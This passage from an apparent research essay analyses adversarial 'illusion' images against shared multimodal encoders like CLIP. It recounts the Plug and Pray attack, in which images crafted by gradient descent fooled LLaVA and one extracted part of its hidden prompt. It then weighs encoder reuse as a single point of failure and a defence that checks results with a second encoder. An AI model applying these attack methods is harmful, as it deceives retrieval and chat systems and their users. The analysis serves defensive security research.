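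The closest tests cover only part of a deployed system. Huang and colleagues used Cohere's commercial encoder, but with text and on research collections. The hub attack on Pinecone's example application involved no language model. On current evidence, attacks that don't require access to the model's weights, such as a plausible false picture with a matching caption, are the most likely to work on a deployed system. These fakes succeeded 22% to 46% of the time on MultimodalQA, in databases much smaller than a real company's.

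## When many systems depend on one encoder

The strongest attacks in the previous sections require the encoder's weights. If many products use the same public encoder, one download gives an attacker that access to all of them. Engineers call a component whose failure brings down everything built on it a single point of failure. The argument that a shared encoder is one has four premises:

1. Many systems reuse a few encoders.
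2. An input with a misplaced embedding misleads every program that uses the embedding.
3. Attackers can obtain the encoder or a close relative of it.
4. Replacing the encoder is slow, because the operator has to encode every stored item again.

### Which encoders developers reuse

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, publishes monthly download counts. One listing shows 28.8 million downloads for ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, compared with 831,000 for the medical model BiomedCLIP and 398,000 for an even larger CLIP-type model from LAION. Another listing shows 33 million for ViT-L/14, while OpenAI's *Model Card* shows 6.4 million. The counts seem to cover different months, so monthly downloads can vary by a factor of five.

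Downloads across Hugging Face are concentrated in a small number of models. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported that the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) found that a small text encoder led in July with 255 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most popular models. CLIP ViT-L/14, at about 30 million, would have roughly 1% of that total.

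These figures are a poor measure of dependence because, as Friedman points out, they count requests for files. A company that fetches a model every time it starts a server may add to the count each time, while a single copy can serve millions of users. The figures also miss redistributed copies. For example, *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* provides an unchanged copy of another version of CLIP for the imaging software Cuvis.AI, and Hugging Face does not track its downloads.

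Developers build multimodal systems on existing encoders. The search vendor Mixpeek names CLIP as a source of its visual embeddings on its product page *clip-vit-large-patch14*. LLaVA also uses CLIP. The survey *Generalist Multimodal AI* (2024) describes NExT-GPT, a model that accepts several modalities through a frozen ImageBind encoder, and ImageBind took its image encoder from OpenCLIP. Newer systems also reuse existing models, but more recent ones. Kurpath and colleagues built the smaller version of Omni-Embed-Mini on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and the larger one on Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B.

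Developers do have alternatives. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 vision encoders with three language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The first premise is therefore well supported for open models, but no public survey appears to show which encoders most commercial products use. OpenAI's model card for CLIP still describes any deployed use as out of scope, but this advice has evidently not stopped developers from reusing the model.

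### Plug and Pray

In *Plug and Pray*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) gave an early warning about reused encoders when they attacked LLaVA's public demo using only CLIP's image encoder. They started with a white background and used gradient descent to make its embedding match that of a photograph of a man riding a bike. Such a search typically took 10 to 15 minutes on a Google Colab GPU.

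When they gave the result to LLaVA, it described the biker and answered questions about his shirt, helmet and backpack. While they were writing the paper, LLaVA's developers replaced its language model, Vicuna, with Llama 2. The old images still worked because the new version used the same image encoder.

In another example, the starting image was a photograph of an airplane and the target was a picture of written instructions. The altered image led LLaVA to reveal part of its hidden initial prompt. Shayegani and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded much less often than attacks with ordinary pictures as targets, possibly because CLIP's training data contained few images of text.

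The paper demonstrates the attack with a few examples but doesn't measure how often it works. The researchers also didn't limit the size of the perturbations, so the images were visibly noisy. But the upgrade was a useful natural experiment because it changed the language model and kept the encoder.

### Programs that use the same encoder differently

The second premise is too strong because programs need different degrees of alignment (see the section on hidden encoders), though this mostly limits attackers who can only send queries.

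Programs may also use different outputs of one encoder. A search engine typically stores one vector per image, but Yang and colleagues note that vision encoders usually produce hundreds, one for each patch of the image. An attack that moves only the overall vector could leave many of the patch vectors unchanged. Such an attack worked on LLaVA in the examples above, but might not work on every program that uses patch vectors.

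Fine-tuning the encoder can also break the attack, as happened with the final AudioCLIP checkpoint. Many developers don't fine-tune it, however. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues kept every vision encoder frozen and trained only the language model and the small network connecting it to the encoder. A more defensible premise is that a closely aligned illusion will probably mislead most programs that use the same output of the same frozen encoder.

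### Access to the weights

Anyone can download CLIP. When a product uses its public weights unchanged, an attacker can craft illusions on exactly the same encoder, so they don't need to transfer from another one. Transfer matters when the attacker has a different encoder from the product's, because illusions made on one family of encoders often fail on another.

An attacker still has to find out which encoder a system uses. Some companies, such as Mixpeek, publish this information. Cuvis.AI's software checks that its copy of CLIP is identical to the published file. This is sensible protection against tampering, but it also ensures that an attacker who downloads that file has the same encoder.

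Companies that keep their weights private avoid this problem, but if thousands of customers use the same embedding interface, an attacker who finds a working image through paid queries may be able to reuse it against all of them. The search would be slow, as it was on Titan, but the attacker would need to do it only once.

### What it costs to replace an encoder

An operator can't switch encoders gradually within one index, because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable. The operator has to re-encode the whole gallery, usually while the old index keeps running.

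No published account appears to document the cost of a large migration, but published prices give a rough idea. At the prices that Zhang and colleagues recorded for Amazon's Titan and Google's interface, encoding a hundred million photographs would cost

$$10^8\times\$0.00006=\$6{,}000\qquad\text{or}\qquad 10^8\times\$0.0025=\$250{,}000$$

At 1,000 images per second, the job would take 28 hours, and at 100 per second almost 12 days. If each new embedding has 1,024 four-byte numbers, the second index would need about 410 gigabytes. The operator would also have to test the new rankings, reset any similarity thresholds and retrain programs that depend on the old embeddings. That work could easily cost more than the encoding at Titan's price.

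Replacing the encoder in a chat model requires new training rather than a rebuilt index. Yang and colleagues trained each combination of encoder and language model in two rounds, on datasets of about 558,000 and 665,000 examples. They say that repeating this for every candidate encoder would be prohibitively expensive.

Partial compatibility between encoders can reduce the work of switching. The smaller version of Omni-Embed-Mini processes text with the same weights as Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, so an operator who switches to it to add images and sound should be able to keep using text embeddings from the older model. However, a hub text made for the old model should also keep its embedding.

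The fourth premise is therefore right that replacing an encoder takes effort, but days of encoding are not a permanent barrier. A bigger problem is that switching from one public encoder to another may not help for long. If the encoders are unrelated, the switch would probably disable most illusions already in the gallery. But an attacker could then make new ones with little effort, while the operator would have to encode the whole gallery again for each further switch.

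### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers have studied similar dependence in hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They note that computer security researchers often compare it to farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop grown everywhere.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack or other shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared, more accurate algorithm. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use the algorithm,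 the second firm to hire gets the runner-up from the same flawed ranking, whereas an independent ranking would add new information.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether systems with shared components fail the same people. They compared the observed rate of failure by every system with the rate expected if failures were independent:

$$H=\frac{P(\text{every system fails the person})}{\prod_i P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

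If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would coincide for 1%. If they coincide for 4%, H is 4.

Sharing training data generally raised H, but the effect of sharing CLIP was more mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognise earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs, and the models trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on CLIP. They suggest that CLIP's broad training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Among the CLIP-based models, those that kept CLIP's features fixed had more failures in common than those that fine-tuned them.

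This finding is compatible with the single-point-of-failure argument, because H measures how often failures coincide on ordinary inputs. An attacker searches for an input that makes the shared encoder fail, and such inputs can be easy to construct even if they are very rare among ordinary photographs. Sharing CLIP could therefore make ordinary failures less alike while making deliberate attacks easier.

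The main defence of monoculture doesn't apply to illusions either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared hiring algorithm need not exclude more people, because the number of jobs stays the same. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring. But the number of systems an illusion can mislead isn't fixed, so one illusion can succeed against all of them at once.

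Hedden and Raghavan describe a model in which gaming one measure raises a candidate's score on that measure alone, while real improvement raises every score a little. Similarly, an illusion raises its score on one encoder, while a relevant picture should score well on all of them. They add that using different algorithms may not remove the incentive to cheat, since a candidate can still pick one firm and game its algorithm.

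When systems use different encoders instead of sharing one, an attacker is less likely to fool all of them but more likely to fool at least one. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of working on any given encoder, and five companies are targets. If they share one encoder, the attacker has a 30% chance of fooling all five and otherwise fools none. If they use five encoders with independent outcomes, the chance of fooling all five is only 0.2%, but the chance of fooling at least one is 83%. The average number of companies fooled is 1.5 in both cases, but with five encoders the attacker needs a separate attack for each.

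### Checking with a second encoder

An operator could get some of the benefit of diversity within one system by checking results with a second, unrelated encoder. This would not require a second full index, because the second encoder could score only the top results from the usual search.

How the operator combines the scores is crucial. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging several algorithms to discourage gaming, provided that real improvement raises the average more than gaming does. Raw cosines fail that condition. Suppose both encoders give true matches a cosine of 0.29 and unrelated pairs 0.09, as ImageBind does, and an illusion reaches 0.96 on the first encoder but has no effect on the second:

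| Item | First encoder | Second encoder | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Illusion | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The illusion wins easily when the scores are averaged but loses when only the lower score counts. Typical cosine similarities differ between real encoders, so the operator would first have to put the scores on a common scale.

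A second encoder has to be accurate as well as different from the first, because requiring both to agree on a label would cause many false alarms if either is weak. For example, AudioCLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs was 27%, so it and ImageBind could both have been right on at most 27% of them.

It is hard to say how different the encoders must be. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) selected six encoders that varied in training objective, architecture and data, but five were vision transformers and three used the same type of contrastive loss. To protect against illusions, an operator should first rule out shared weights, because shared ancestry is the best-supported explanation for why illusions transfer between encoders.

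A second encoder can fail as a check because one perturbation can fool several encoders at once, as the illusions made on two OpenCLIP models did. An attacker who knows both encoders can include both in the loss. Keeping the second encoder secret helps somewhat. If the operator picks it at random from 20 suitable encoders and the attacker's image works on four of them, the check will miss the image one time in five. But the attacks on commercial chat models show that images made on a few public encoders can work on systems the attacker has never inspected, so the real miss rate could be much higher. A hardened second encoder might lower it but would be somewhat less accurate.

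### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing information is which encoders deployed products use, including the exact versions and whether developers fine-tuned them. A survey of vendors could collect this information, which download counts don't provide.

Researchers could make adversarial images with one popular public encoder and submit the same images to many products, with the owners' permission. The test would also need products built on other encoders for comparison, and unaltered images to measure ordinary mistakes. If the adversarial images misled most products that shared the encoder, across search, classification and chat, but few of the others, that would largely confirm the argument. If they failed on most products that shared the encoder, the work developers do after choosing an encoder would be protecting their products more than the laboratory results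 suggest.

The second-encoder check needs a different test, in which the attacker knows the defence and the candidate encoders but not which one the operator chose. The results should include how many legitimate uploads the check rejects. A detailed record of one large migration, including its cost and the time until the old index went offline, would help test the fourth premise.
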